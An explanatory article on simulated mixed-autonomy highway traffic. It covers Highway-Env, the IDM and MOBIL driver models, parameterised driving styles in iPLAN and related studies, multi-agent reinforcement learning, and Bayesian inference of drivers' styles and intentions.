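# Diverse Driving Styles and the Inference of Other Drivers' Intentions in Simulated Mixed Traffic

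## Simulated highways, driver models and learning vehicles

Mixed autonomy is traffic in which automated vehicles share the road with human drivers or simulations of them. An automated vehicle has to anticipate what the cars around it will do. It can measure a neighbouring car's position and speed, but not the driver's style (lasting tendencies such as a preferred speed or following gap) or intention (what the driver is about to do in the next few seconds). Researchers study this problem on simulated highways, where several vehicles learn to drive by trial and error among other cars. They want to know how well these vehicles can predict what their neighbours will do, and how differences in driving style affect those predictions.

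*Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, a survey by Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), describes simulation as a cheap and controlled way to test automated vehicles, which already operate on public roads. Simulated crashes hurt nobody, and researchers can run the same stretch of road many times while changing only the drivers on it. However, the results are only as good as the simulated drivers.

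### What a vehicle observes and does

Highway-Env, a small open-source simulator that Edouard Leurent released in 2018, shows cars from above on a flat road. The default set-up, listed on the Farama Foundation's *Highway* page, has four lanes, 50 other vehicles and episodes of 40 seconds. The simulator updates the cars' motion 15 times a second, but the ego vehicle (the one whose decisions are being studied) chooses an action only once a second. The ego vehicle gains reward for speed between 20 and 30 m/s (72 to 108 km/h) and for keeping right, and loses reward for colliding.

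The ego vehicle observes a short table of numbers. In the usual format, described on the Farama Foundation's *Observations* page, each vehicle has one row, with the ego vehicle on top, and the columns give position and velocity along and across the road. The default table has five rows and leaves out the vehicles behind. The optional "observe_intentions" setting adds the other vehicles' destinations, but these are not much help on a highway, where the next few seconds matter. The table has no columns for planned lane changes, indicator lights or preferred following gaps. It also omits acceleration, so the ego vehicle can detect braking only by comparing two successive tables.

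*iPLAN* (Wu, Chandra and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for vehicles that estimate their neighbours' styles and intentions as they drive. It gives each learner a wider view, covering up to 15 other vehicles within 100 m along the road in either direction and 20 m to either side. Each vehicle's row in the learner's table of observations also includes an identity number. Without it, a learner would have trouble matching the rows in one second's table to those in the last, and could not easily build up a history of any single driver.

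The learner picks one of five options: lane left, idle, lane right, faster or slower. According to the Farama Foundation's *Actions* page, these change a target lane and a target speed, and a low-level controller handles the steering and acceleration. An unavailable option, such as lane left from the leftmost lane, counts as idle. In the Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.vehicle.controller*, the default target speeds are 20, 25 and 30 m/s, so "faster" raises the target to the next of these speeds.

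The speed controller is simple. The Farama Foundation's *Control* page gives it as

$$\text{acceleration} = K_p\,(v_{\text{target}} - v),$$

where $v$ is the current speed and $K_p$ is a constant, about 1.67 per second in the code. A car at 20 m/s with a new target of 25 m/s therefore starts with an acceleration command of about 8.3 m/s², which fades as the car approaches its target. Steering works through a chain of similar corrections: the distance from the centre of the target lane sets a sideways speed, the sideways speed sets a heading, and the heading sets the angle of the front wheels.

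The speed formula does not take the car ahead into account. A learner that idles at 25 m/s behind a car doing 20 m/s will drive into it unless it picks another action in time. Because the lowest default target is 20 m/s, a learner stuck behind a car doing 15 m/s cannot match its speed and has to change lane. In the standard simulator, then, the learner itself must avoid collisions, and a bad guess about a neighbour can cause one. Wu and colleagues mention a different kind of controller, the car-following model described next, as an example of what could carry out the actions in their highway. Such a controller brakes automatically for the car ahead, so collision counts from the two arrangements would not measure quite the same skill.

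### How the scripted drivers move

The other cars on the road follow fixed rules. For speed the rule is the Intelligent Driver Model, or IDM, which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, presented in 2000. It gives a car's acceleration from its speed $v$, its gap $s$ to the car ahead and the rate $\Delta v$ at which it is closing that gap:

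$$\dot v = a\,\big[\,1-(v/v_0)^{\delta}-(s^*/s)^{2}\,\big]$$

$$s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

The desired gap, $s^*$, consists of a fixed minimum distance, a part that grows with speed, and a part that grows when the car is catching up with the one in front. The remaining symbols are the driver's parameters. The defaults in the table come from the Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.vehicle.behavior*.

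| Symbol | Meaning | Default in Highway-Env |
|---|---|---|
| $v_0$ | Desired speed on an empty road | The driver's target speed, capped at the speed limit |
| $T$ | Desired time gap to the car ahead | 1.5 s |
| $s_0$ | Minimum distance, kept even at a standstill | 10 m, of which 5 m is the length of a car |
| $a$ | Acceleration from rest on an empty road | 3 m/s² |
| $b$ | Comfortable braking | 5 m/s² |
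| $\delta$ | How abruptly acceleration fades near the desired speed | 4 |

The bracket in the acceleration formula balances the driver's tendency to speed up against the need to hold back. On an empty road the gap is huge, the last term vanishes, and the car accelerates until it reaches $v_0$. In traffic the last term reduces the acceleration. For example, suppose a driver with the default parameters and a desired speed of 30 m/s follows a car doing 25 m/s. The desired gap is 10 + 25 × 1.5 = 47.5 m, but the car settles about 66 m back. It is still below its desired speed, so a small tendency to accelerate remains, and the braking term balances this only at the greater distance. If the car ahead then drops to 20 m/s, the desired gap rises to about 64 m and the follower starts to brake at roughly 1.2 m/s².

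The braking rule explains the "intelligent" in the model's name. Treiber and colleagues show that a car approaching a standing obstacle brakes at about $b_k^2/b$, where $b_k$ is the steady deceleration it would need to stop just in time. In a comfortable situation, where $b_k$ is below $b$, the car brakes more gently than $b_k$. When $b_k$ is above $b$, it brakes harder than $b_k$, which brings the situation back under control. For this reason, they describe the model as collision-free. However, this holds only in a single lane with unlimited braking. Highway-Env caps braking at 6 m/s², and a car that cuts in can leave a gap too short for any formula to prevent a collision.

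For lane changes the scripted drivers use MOBIL, short for "minimising overall braking induced by lane changes", which Arne Kesting, Martin Treiber and Dirk Helbing published in 2007. The idea is to compare accelerations. Let $c$ be the car that is considering a change, $n$ the car that would end up behind it in the new lane, and $o$ the car behind it now. A plain $a$ with one of these letters is that car's acceleration if nobody changes lane, and a tilde marks its acceleration after the change. The Farama Foundation's *Behavior* page gives two conditions, and the driver changes lane only if both hold:

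$$\tilde a_n \ge -b_{\text{safe}}$$

$$\tilde a_c - a_c + p\,\big[(\tilde a_n - a_n) + (\tilde a_o - a_o)\big] \ge \Delta a_{\text{th}}$$

The upper, safety condition requires that the lane change not force the new follower to brake harder than $b_{\text{safe}}$. The lower, incentive condition requires the driver's gain plus the two followers' gains or losses, weighted by the politeness factor $p$, to exceed a threshold $\Delta a_{\text{th}}$, so that drivers do not change lanes for trivial advantages.

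An example shows how $p$ affects lane changes. Suppose a lane change would increase the driver's acceleration by 0.8 m/s², make the new follower brake at 1.8 m/s² where it had been cruising, and increase the old follower's acceleration by 0.2 m/s². The change passes the safety test because the new follower's braking is below Highway-Env's default limit of 2 m/s². At $p = 0$, the total is 0.8 m/s², which exceeds the default threshold of 0.2 m/s², so the driver changes lanes. At $p = 0.5$, the total is 0.8 − 0.5 × (1.8 − 0.2) = 0, so the driver stays.

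Treiber and Kesting (2009), in *Modeling Lane-Changing Decisions with MOBIL*, describe the politeness factor $p$ as a scale from purely egoistic to more cooperative driving. They also note that a "pushy" driver can clear the lane ahead by following closely, because a polite driver considers the benefit to a faster car behind when deciding whether to move over. *Effects of Controller Heterogeneity on Autonomous Vehicle Traffic* (2020) treats negative values of $p$ as aggressiveness, since a driver with a negative $p$ counts other drivers' losses as a gain.

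MOBIL computes all its accelerations with the car-following model, so a driver's IDM parameters affect lane changes as well as following distance. In Highway-Env, a scripted driver estimates how hard the new follower will brake from its own preferred gap and braking, not the follower's. A driver with a short preferred gap therefore treats the follower as if it also preferred short gaps. This makes no difference when all drivers are alike, but in mixed traffic the safety check can misjudge the drivers who differ most from the one changing lanes.

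### Several learners on one road

Mathematically, this setting is a partially observable stochastic game. It is a "game" because each agent's outcome depends on what the others do, and "stochastic" because chance may affect the outcome. At each step, the state consists of the positions and velocities of all the cars. Each agent receives its own partial view of the state and chooses an action. The combined actions then affect how the state changes, and each agent receives its own reward. Wu and colleagues add a hidden parameter for each agent, which shapes its behaviour and which the others cannot observe. They assume that an agent's strategy stays fixed within an episode but may change between episodes.

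Separate rewards matter because the agents have no common goal. In the iPLAN highway, a learner earns up to 0.4 per step for speed and up to 0.1 for keeping right, and loses 1 for a collision. Two learners heading for the same opening in the next lane would both gain from it, but at most one can take it. The collision penalty equals only two steps of perfect driving, so most of the loss from an early crash is the reward the vehicle would have earned over the rest of the episode.

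Agents learn in this game through reinforcement learning. An agent starts with a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each action given what the agent observes. It drives, collects rewards, and adjusts the policy so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The aim is to maximise the expected value of

$$\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t ,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. Nobody shows the agent how to drive. In a common arrangement it has a second component, the critic, which estimates how much reward to expect from the present situation, and the policy shifts toward actions that turned out better than the critic's estimate. Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, is a popular algorithm of this type that keeps each adjustment small.

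With one learner among scripted cars this works tolerably well, because the scripted cars follow the same rules from the first episode to the last. With several learners, the world changes under each of them. The probability that agent $i$ ends up in state $s'$ after taking action $a_i$ in state $s$ is

$$P_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} p(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i}) \prod_{j \neq i} \pi_j(a_j \mid o_j),$$

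where $a_{-i}$ stands for the actions of all the other agents, $\pi_j$ for the policy of agent $j$ and $o_j$ for what that agent observes. The physics $p$ never changes. The policies $\pi_j$ change with every round of training, and $P_i$ changes with them. A learner may find that it can safely move in ahead of another learner because that car always slows down. A few thousand episodes later the other car has found that holding its speed pays better, and the same lane change ends in a crash. Specialists call this non-stationarity, and Rahmani and colleagues count it among the main difficulties of the approach, since it can keep training from settling down.

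Unknown driving styles and shifting policies are separate problems. A scripted driver with a hidden preference for short gaps does not make the environment non-stationary, because it follows the same rule throughout, but the learner cannot see what that rule is. The iPLAN highway has 50 scripted vehicles and five learners, so most of a learner's neighbours have hidden styles and only a few have shifting policies.

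Researchers usually address non-stationarity by sharing information among agents only during training, an approach called centralised training with decentralised execution. MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO, uses a central critic that takes all the agents' observations as input. When a car brakes for a reason the agent behind it could not see, the critic can take that reason into account, so its estimates are steadier. After training, each vehicle acts without the critic, using only its own observations.

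QMIX achieves the same goal differently. Each agent estimates the value of its own actions, and a central network combines these estimates into a single value for the whole group. The combined value must never fall when one agent's estimate rises. This restriction ensures that the combined value is highest when every agent picks the action it rates highest. The central network must also work out how much each agent contributed to a shared reward.

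Independent PPO (IPPO) uses decentralised training. Each vehicle runs its own copy of the algorithm and learns only from its own observations, without a shared critic, shared network weights or messages. This does not protect the agents from non-stationarity, but it resembles a real road, where cars from different makers do not share a critic.

In the iPLAN comparison, the centralised methods train on the sum of all the learners' rewards, while the decentralised ones train on individual rewards, so a difference in results could come from the reward as easily as from the shared information. The centralised methods receive the identity, position and velocity of every vehicle on the road, including scripted ones, but not its driving style. Their critics still have to infer from motion which drivers are aggressive.

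### How good the scripted drivers are

Rahmani and colleagues judge that rules such as IDM and MOBIL capture the large-scale behaviour of traffic but struggle to reproduce how much individual drivers vary and how they adapt. The history of the IDM supports this view, since Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing designed it to explain traffic jams. They drew on a sample of about 100 traffic breakdowns on German freeways, simulated stretches of up to 13 km with identical vehicles, and obtained the observed types of congestion by varying one parameter, the time gap $T$. Their results are good evidence about jams but provide very little about whether any single simulated car moves like one driven by a person. They also wrote that a closer quantitative fit would require different types of driver.

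The lack of adaptation is harder to fix. People probably change their following distance after an hour in a jam, or after someone has just cut in, but a driver with fixed IDM parameters keeps the same distance as at the start of the trip.

The alternatives to scripted drivers also have problems. Some simulators replay recorded trajectories, which are realistic until the automated vehicle does something new, because the recorded cars cannot react. Drivers that learn by imitating recorded humans do react, but small errors lead them into situations missing from the recordings, where they drive worse. One family of imitation methods tends to collapse into a single way of driving, a serious flaw if the aim is a varied population. Researchers have used reinforcement learning mostly to control the automated vehicle and much less to produce diverse traffic around it, and vehicles that train only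 against copies of themselves may develop habits no human has. The survey reports fast progress in tools, with the driving simulator Nocturne running at more than 2,000 steps a second and newer ones considerably faster, but it does not identify a replacement for the scripted driver that is realistic, reactive and varied.

Researchers can also check a learner's estimates of a scripted driver's preferred gap, desired speed and politeness against the true values, because they set those values themselves. Recordings of real motorway traffic do not include the true value of a parameter such as $T$.

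That advantage matters only if the drivers differ, and in Highway-Env they barely do by default. Every IDM driver has a default politeness of zero, and the built-in randomisation routine varies only the exponent $\delta$, between 3.5 and 4.5. Across that range, the acceleration of a driver travelling at 25 m/s on an empty road, with a target speed of 30 m/s, rises from about 1.4 to 1.7 m/s². A learner could ignore this difference and perform almost as well. Getting real variety requires deliberately changing other parameters or using the separate aggressive and defensive driver types that the simulator also includes.

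## What makes a traffic population heterogeneous

Traffic is heterogeneous when different vehicles respond differently to the same situation. A difference in speed alone does not show this, since the slower car may be stuck behind a truck. Aggressive driving does not show it either, because traffic in which everyone tailgates is homogeneous. Wu and colleagues call traffic heterogeneous when driving styles, vehicle dynamics and vehicle types vary widely. In their experiment, vehicles that learn separately also differ in their policies.

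If all drivers follow one formula, such as the IDM, then driver $i$ accelerates at time $t$ by $f(x_i(t);\theta_i(t))$. Here $x_i$ is the situation (speed, gap and closing rate) and $\theta_i$ is the driver's set of parameters. Heterogeneity is the spread in $\theta$. For a single parameter, such as the desired time gap $T$, the spread has two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(T) = \operatorname{Var}\big(\bar T_i\big) + \operatorname{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(T_i(t))\big],$$

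where $\bar T_i$ is driver $i$'s own average. The variance of these averages measures how much drivers differ from one another, while the expected variance around them measures how much a driver changes over time. If drivers change a lot and their averages barely differ, there is no lasting style to infer.

### Differences between drivers and within one driver

Drivers differ in lasting ways. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Car-Following Behavior on Urban Expressways in Shanghai*, fitted the IDM to the everyday driving of 42 people, using 50 periods of car-following from each. With a driver's own parameters, the model's error in reproducing the gap was 19% in periods not used for fitting. With another driver's parameters, the error was 31%, and the simulation produced five collisions where the real drivers had none. The fitted time gap ranged from about 0.4 s at the 5th percentile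 to 1.4 s at the 95th. These are the values that make the model fit best, and they may differ from what a driver would report or an observer would measure. The time gaps the researchers measured directly averaged 1.8 s, twice the fitted average.

Measuring how much one driver varies requires observing the same person in the same situation repeatedly. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Strictly Proper Scoring-Rule Theory for Calibrating Stochastic Car-Following Models*, analysed 11 people who followed an automated car through the same sequence of speeds up to 12 times each. Differences between drivers made up 75.3% of the residual variance, and changes within a driver made up the other 24.7%. Drivers' deviations from the model's predicted acceleration also persisted, with a correlation of 0.57 between deviations five seconds apart, compared with 0.22 for a simulated driver with ordinary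 random noise. A temporary deviation can therefore last long enough to be mistaken for a habit.

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps*, report less encouraging results for recognising a driver's style quickly. In their study, 63 people each completed up to four simulator drives of about eight minutes. Stable differences between people explained 52–61% of the variance in the main driving measures, such as a person's average time gap over a drive. But when they fitted the IDM to single episodes of close following, only 16% of the variance in the desired time gap lay between drivers, while 29% lay between drives by the same person and 55% between episodes within a drive.

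The two results are compatible because averaging over eight minutes cancels much of the variation between episodes. Some of the 55% is estimation error, since a few seconds of driving give a poor estimate of $T$. When Chen and colleagues kept only episodes of at least 30 seconds, the share of variation between drivers rose to 37%. The participants were mostly young students wearing virtual-reality headsets, so the exact shares may not carry over to real roads. Still, a vehicle on a highway usually has to estimate a neighbour's driving style from something closer to one episode than to a whole drive.

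Scripted drivers normally leave out this variation. In the iPLAN highway, for example, each driver's strategy is fixed within an episode, so all the variance in $T$ is between drivers, and every second of observation is evidence about the same values. This makes a learner's task easier than it would be among people.

### Vehicle types and learned policies

A change in the mix of vehicle types can alter the average behaviour of traffic even if no driver changes how they drive. When Chen and colleagues raised the share of automated trucks in their simulator study from 20% to 80%, the time that people spent at gaps below 1.5 s fell from 28.5% to 18.1%. People's gaps behind cars stayed about the same, as did their gaps behind trucks, but they kept further back from trucks than from cars and now spent 48% of their following time behind a truck instead of 8%. On real roads the effect might go the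 other way, because earlier field studies found that people follow light trucks and vans more closely than cars.

Automated and human-driven cars may also count as different types. *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic* (2026) reports clearly different fitted IDM parameters for the four combinations of automated or human follower and leader, and the follower's type is a major source of the difference. *From Micro to Macro Flow Modeling* (2025) compares how smoothly vehicles accelerate and finds larger differences among individual vehicles of either type than between the two types. The papers measure different aspects of behaviour, so their results do not contradict each other. They suggest that knowing whether a neighbouring vehicle is automated helps predict its behaviour, but that a good deal of individual variation remains.

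Learned policies differ in ways that parameters such as $T$ or a politeness factor cannot summarise. The five iPLAN learners have the same reward and the same kind of neural network, but they train separately, so one may come to brake early when a car merges ahead, while another changes lane. An observer could discover this difference only by watching them drive. If all five used a single network, as vehicles often do in self-play, this source of variety would disappear. It is minor in the iPLAN highway because scripted drivers far outnumber the learners.

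### Turning a style into numbers

A simulated driver becomes "aggressive" when a researcher assigns it certain parameter values. Researchers can take typical values from the driver-model literature. In *Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States*, a study of lane changes on a four-lane freeway, Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2020) started from values that MOBIL's creators had published for timid, normal and aggressive drivers, and adjusted some so that "normal" lies exactly halfway between the extremes.

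Mavrogiannis, Chandra and Manocha (2020), in *B-GAP*, searched for the values automatically instead. They used CMetric, an algorithm that scores how aggressively a car moves. It treats cars as points in a network and tracks how central each one is over time and how many neighbours it has encountered. Overtaking and weaving change a car's centrality quickly, while a speeding car keeps meeting new neighbours. The search begins with random IDM and MOBIL values, simulates the traffic and scores the result. If a car meant to be aggressive scores too low, the program lowers the car's politeness, raises its acceleration and repeats the simulation until the score reaches a target.

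The targets are the weak point, because Mavrogiannis and colleagues chose them heuristically. The procedure guarantees that the aggressive cars drive more aggressively than the conservative ones, as measured by CMetric, but not that either group drives like a real group of people.

Wu and colleagues adapted iPLAN's driver types from this work and changed the labels. Mavrogiannis and colleagues have only two types, conservative and aggressive. Their conservative driver has a time gap of 1.5 s and an acceleration of 3 m/s², the same values as iPLAN's *normal* driver. The iPLAN conservative driver is a third, more cautious type. The table compares the iPLAN types with those of Sunberg and Kochenderfer, whose values are in the three unlabeled columns. The letter $l$ stands for car length.

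| Parameter | Timid | Normal | Aggressive | iPLAN conservative | iPLAN normal | iPLAN aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desired or default speed (m/s) | 27.8 | 33.3 | 38.9 | 23–25 | 23–25 | 35–40 |
| Desired time gap (s) | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Minimum distance (m) | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 8.0 + $l$ | 5.0 + $l$ | 0.5 |
| IDM acceleration (m/s²) | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
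| Comfortable braking (m/s²) | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 9.0 |
| Top speed (m/s) | – | – | – | 40 | 40 | 50 |
| Limit on acceleration (m/s²) | – | – | – | 5.0 | 6.0 | 9.0 |
| Politeness | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | – | – | – |
| Safe braking limit (m/s²) | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | – | – | – |
| Lane-change threshold (m/s²) | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | – | – | – |

The labels are not comparable across studies. The iPLAN conservative driver accelerates as hard as Sunberg and Kochenderfer's aggressive driver and brakes harder, while their timid driver prefers a higher speed than the iPLAN normal driver. A claim that a method copes with "aggressive" traffic therefore means little without the parameter values that define "aggressive".

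Sunberg and Kochenderfer's accelerations are closer to those of real drivers than iPLAN's are. In the Shanghai data, the fitted IDM acceleration averaged 0.84 m/s², with a 95th percentile of 1.3 m/s². iPLAN's aggressive driver has an acceleration of 6 m/s², and its "comfortable" braking of 9 m/s² is near the limit of ordinary tyres on a dry road. If its minimum distance includes the length of a car, as Highway-Env's default does, the driver's desired stopping position would overlap the car ahead. This matters little at highway speed, where the time gap makes up nearly all of the desired distance.

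The iPLAN list has no values for lane changes, but Mavrogiannis and colleagues give some. Their conservative driver has a politeness of 0.5 and refuses a lane change that would make the new follower brake harder than 3 m/s². Their aggressive driver has a politeness of zero and a limit of 9 m/s², so it will cut in even if the car behind has to make an emergency stop. Unless the iPLAN types inherit these settings, they differ in lane changing only through their car-following values.

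### The design of Heterogeneous Highway

In Wu and colleagues' environment, Heterogeneous Highway, 50 scripted vehicles and five learners share eight lanes for episodes of 90 steps. All vehicles are the same size, so they differ only in the accelerations and top speeds in the table. These vary with driving style, and an aggressive driver always has the more powerful car. The environment has no trucks, buses or motorcycles, although Wu and colleagues mention them when they define heterogeneous traffic.

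Each learner sees at most 15 other vehicles, up to 100 m ahead or behind. It earns a speed reward that rises from zero at 20 m/s to its maximum at 30 m/s, a smaller reward for keeping right, and a penalty for collisions. Correct guesses about other drivers earn no separate reward, so they affect the total only by helping the vehicle drive faster or avoid crashes.

A learner can identify aggressive drivers almost immediately by their speed. A car doing 37 m/s must be aggressive, because the other two types normally drive no faster than 25 m/s. But normal and conservative drivers share the same range of 23 to 25 m/s, so a learner cannot tell them apart by speed on an open road. They differ only in how they follow and accelerate. If both want to drive at 24 m/s but have settled behind a car doing 20 m/s, the IDM puts the normal driver about 56 m back and the conservative driver about 68 m back.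 These distances include one 5 m car length and assume the usual exponent of 4. A learner could notice this difference, but only after the two cars had caught up with a slower vehicle and stopped adjusting their speed.

Aggressive drivers are easy to recognise, but they are also in view for the shortest time. An aggressive driver at 37.5 m/s gains 12.5 m every second on a learner doing 25 m/s, so if nothing holds it up, it crosses the learner's whole 200 m field of view in 16 seconds. Normal and conservative drivers are hard to tell apart, but the learner has much longer to observe them. At 24 m/s, either would take 200 seconds to cross the same field of view, which is longer than the episode at the simulator's default of one step per second.

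### Mild and chaotic traffic

Wu and colleagues run this highway with two compositions, which they call *mild* and *chaotic*.

| Composition | Normal | Aggressive | Conservative | Chance that two random scripted drivers differ in type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 80% | 10% | 10% | 34% |
| Chaotic | 40% | 30% | 30% | 66% |

On average, mild traffic has 40 normal, five aggressive and five conservative drivers, while chaotic traffic has 20, 15 and 15. Both scenarios have the same number of vehicles, the same number of lanes and the same density setting, which spaces the vehicles at the start. "Chaotic" therefore refers to the mix of drivers, not to how crowded the road is. A difference in results between the two scenarios is evidence about the effect of that mix, not about the effect of adding more cars.

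Chaotic traffic is more aggressive than mild traffic as well as more varied, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of heterogeneity. Calculated from the midpoint of each default speed range, the average preferred speed of the scripted drivers rises from 25.4 m/s in mild traffic to 28.1 m/s in chaotic traffic, and the standard deviation rises from 4.1 to 6.2 m/s. If learners crash more often in chaotic traffic, the cause could be the greater variety or the larger number of fast cars that brake late. A third scenario in which every driver was aggressive would help separate these explanations, since it would have the most aggression and the least variety.

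Mavrogiannis and colleagues tested a single learner on a four-lane road. They varied the share of aggressive drivers from 0% to 100%, with conservative drivers making up the rest, and ran the test with 5 vehicles and with 40. The learner, which had trained among both types, collided less often when all the drivers were of one type than when the types were mixed. The researchers say the combination of slow and aggressive vehicles confused it. This suggests that a mix of driving styles causes difficulty beyond what aggression alone causes. However, this is only one experiment, and the researchers tuned the learner's rewards by hand and used the same rewards for every mix.

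Their results also show why equal density at the start may not last. A second learner, trained among identical default drivers, collided less in aggressive traffic than in mixed or conservative traffic because the aggressive drivers sped away and left an empty stretch of road around it, not because it had learned to handle them. The same could happen in the iPLAN highway, where chaotic traffic has three times as many fast cars. Late in an episode, the density around a learner could differ between the two scenarios, even though the vehicles start out equally spaced.

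### Fixed types and continuous styles

Three fixed types are convenient, but people probably do not fall into three groups with nothing in between. Sunberg and Kochenderfer treat their timid and aggressive drivers as the ends of a range and draw each simulated driver from somewhere along it. In the simplest version a single number $u$ between 0 and 1, the driver's aggressiveness, sets every parameter:

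$$\theta = \theta_{\text{timid}} + u\,(\theta_{\text{aggressive}} - \theta_{\text{timid}}).$$

In one version of the population, a single number $u$ sets every parameter, so a driver with $u = 0.25$ has a desired speed of 30.6 m/s, a time gap of 1.75 s and a politeness of 0.75. In another version, the parameters are independent, so a driver may prefer to go very fast and still be considerate about changing lanes. A third version lies in between, with a correlation of 0.75. Each parameter has the same range in all three versions, but the versions differ in how much an observer can infer about the other traits from one of them. When $u$ sets every parameter, an observer who has measured a driver's speed on an open road can also work out that driver's politeness.

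*NOVA* (2026), which derives driver models from recorded traffic, roughly supports describing drivers with a single number, since one measure of aggressiveness accounts for nearly all the variance between drivers in its data. It also finds that reaction time is statistically independent of how strongly a driver responds. The IDM has no reaction delay, so neither population in the table includes this trait. Three types may still be a reasonable approximation, since three groups fitted the drivers in *NOVA* clearly better than two. But iPLAN's normal and conservative drivers are close together, while its aggressive drivers are far from both. A learner trained on these types never encounters a scripted driver with a default speed of 30 m/s.

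Varying the rewards can also produce a continuum of driving styles. The researcher decides how much a vehicle gains from speed and loses from a collision, rather than setting a time gap, and the vehicle learns its behaviour from these rewards. In the iPLAN highway, every learner has the same reward weights. Raising the collision weight for some vehicles and lowering it for others would produce drivers ranging from cautious to bold, who could adapt to the situation in ways that a fixed formula does not allow. Mavrogiannis and colleagues also adjusted rewards when tuning their learner, raising the speed reward when it drove too slowly.

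Reward weights are harder to interpret than driver-model parameters because they affect behaviour indirectly. Sunberg and Kochenderfer's automated car, which plans its actions by simulating possible futures, gains reward for reaching the far lane within 1,000 m and loses reward when any vehicle brakes hard or becomes very slow. They varied the weight on this safety penalty from 0.5 to 8. A higher weight generally produced a more cautious car, but for two of the simpler planning methods, an increase in the weight did not make the runs safer overall. They suggest this was probably because the cautious car stayed on the road longer and had more time to encounter unsafe situations. Hard braking per kilometre still fell. Evenly spaced weights therefore do not guarantee evenly spaced driving styles, so a researcher who wants such a range has to measure how the trained vehicles drive.

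## Why the same motion can mean different things

Suppose a car travelling at 24 m/s is 40 m behind another car travelling at 20 m/s and shows no sign of slowing down. The ego vehicle is a little further back in the next lane. The driver of the faster car may be aggressive and prefer to follow closely, may be a normal driver holding speed to change lanes and overtake, or may be inattentive and not have noticed the slower car.

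Under the IDM with the iPLAN parameters, an aggressive driver in this position would accelerate at only about 0.2 m/s², which is hard to distinguish from the steady speed of someone looking at a phone. The same parameters rule out a normal driver who intends to stay in the lane, because that driver would already be braking at about 6 m/s², the limit. These figures, like the other worked examples below, are illustrative calculations, not experimental results.

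The ambiguity is temporary. The aggressive driver slows down and settles about 26 m behind the leader. The overtaking driver changes lanes, possibly in front of the ego vehicle. The inattentive driver hits the leader after about nine seconds.

### Style, intention and momentary response

A driver accelerates and steers in response to the current traffic, and the driver's style and intention together shape that response. Other vehicles can observe only the response.

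*A Taxonomy and Review of Algorithms for Modeling and Predicting Human Driver* (Brown, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2020) classifies 200 driver models along similar lines. An intention is what a driver is trying to do, and a trait affects how the driver does it. Traits include fatigue and distraction as well as style, so a trait can be temporary. An observer who mistakes a few seconds of distraction for a lasting style will keep making wrong predictions once the driver is paying attention again.

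The boundary between intention and trait is blurry. Brown and colleagues point out that a single reward function can cover both, since a driver may intend to change lanes simply because they value speed and are behind a slow car.

iPLAN divides things differently. Wu and colleagues give each driver a "behavioral incentive", which stands for driving style, and an "instant incentive", which stands for the response to nearby traffic. But they also describe the behavioral incentive as the answer to which action the driver will probably take next, and that is closer to an intention. A planned overtaking manoeuvre could therefore show up in either estimate. If iPLAN predicts a neighbour's motion well, this alone does not prove that it has recognised the neighbour's style.

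### The inference as Bayes' rule

An observer can assign a probability to every pair of style $s$ and intention $g$. Let $x$ be the traffic situation and $y$ the motion that the observer sees. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(s,g\mid y,x)=\frac{P(y\mid s,g,x)\;P(g\mid s,x)\;P(s)}{\sum_{s',g'}P(y\mid s',g',x)\;P(g'\mid s',x)\;P(s')}.$$

The prior, or starting guess, $P(s)$ is the share of drivers with style $s$. $P(g\mid s,x)$ is how often drivers of that style have intention $g$ in situation $x$, and $P(y\mid s,g,x)$ is how likely the observed motion $y$ would be given that style, intention and situation. The denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. Inattention is an extra value of $g$ that means "no plan". Using $P(s)$ instead of $P(s\mid x)$ is a simplification, because fast drivers end up behind slower cars more often than slow drivers do.

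To find the probability that the closing car will change lane, the observer adds up the probabilities of all the pairs that include a lane change, whatever the driver's style. Style still affects the result, because learning that the driver was normal would rule out a preference for short gaps as the explanation and make overtaking and inattention both more likely.

Wu and colleagues write that existing prediction methods often struggle to predict intentions in dense traffic with heterogeneous drivers. One can reconstruct an argument for why heterogeneity in particular would make prediction harder, though each of its claims holds only in part. The same motion fits several combinations of driving style and intention. When drivers vary more, an observer has less idea in advance which combination to expect, and mistakes about several neighbouring drivers add up.

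### One motion fits several pairs

When driving styles vary, the same motion has more possible explanations. If every driver were normal, one who held their speed 40 m behind a slower car would have to be either inattentive or about to overtake. If the population includes aggressive drivers, the driver could also be one of them.

However, whether the explanations can be told apart depends on the situation as well as the population. Jain, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations*, simulated two cars in a single lane and estimated the desired speed of the one behind. The desired speeds clustered around 6 and 14 m/s. When the car in front was fast enough not to hold up the other, the estimate was precise. When the rear driver wanted to go faster than the leader allowed, the estimate remained broad, with two peaks, and close to the prior.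 The population was the same in both cases. (Dense traffic holds up more cars and so hides more desired speeds.)

Some parameters are hard to recover even from recordings of real drivers. In *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections*, Khakpour, Li and colleagues (2026) modelled drivers at four intersections in Washington, D.C. Each driver in the model minimises a personal cost function while anticipating what the others will do. Ten parameters describe each driver, including a desired speed, a delay in perceiving other cars, and weights on smooth driving, keeping a gap and avoiding predicted conflicts with crossing traffic. They fitted these parameters to 819 vehicles and reproduced the vehicles' paths with an average position error of 1.00 m.

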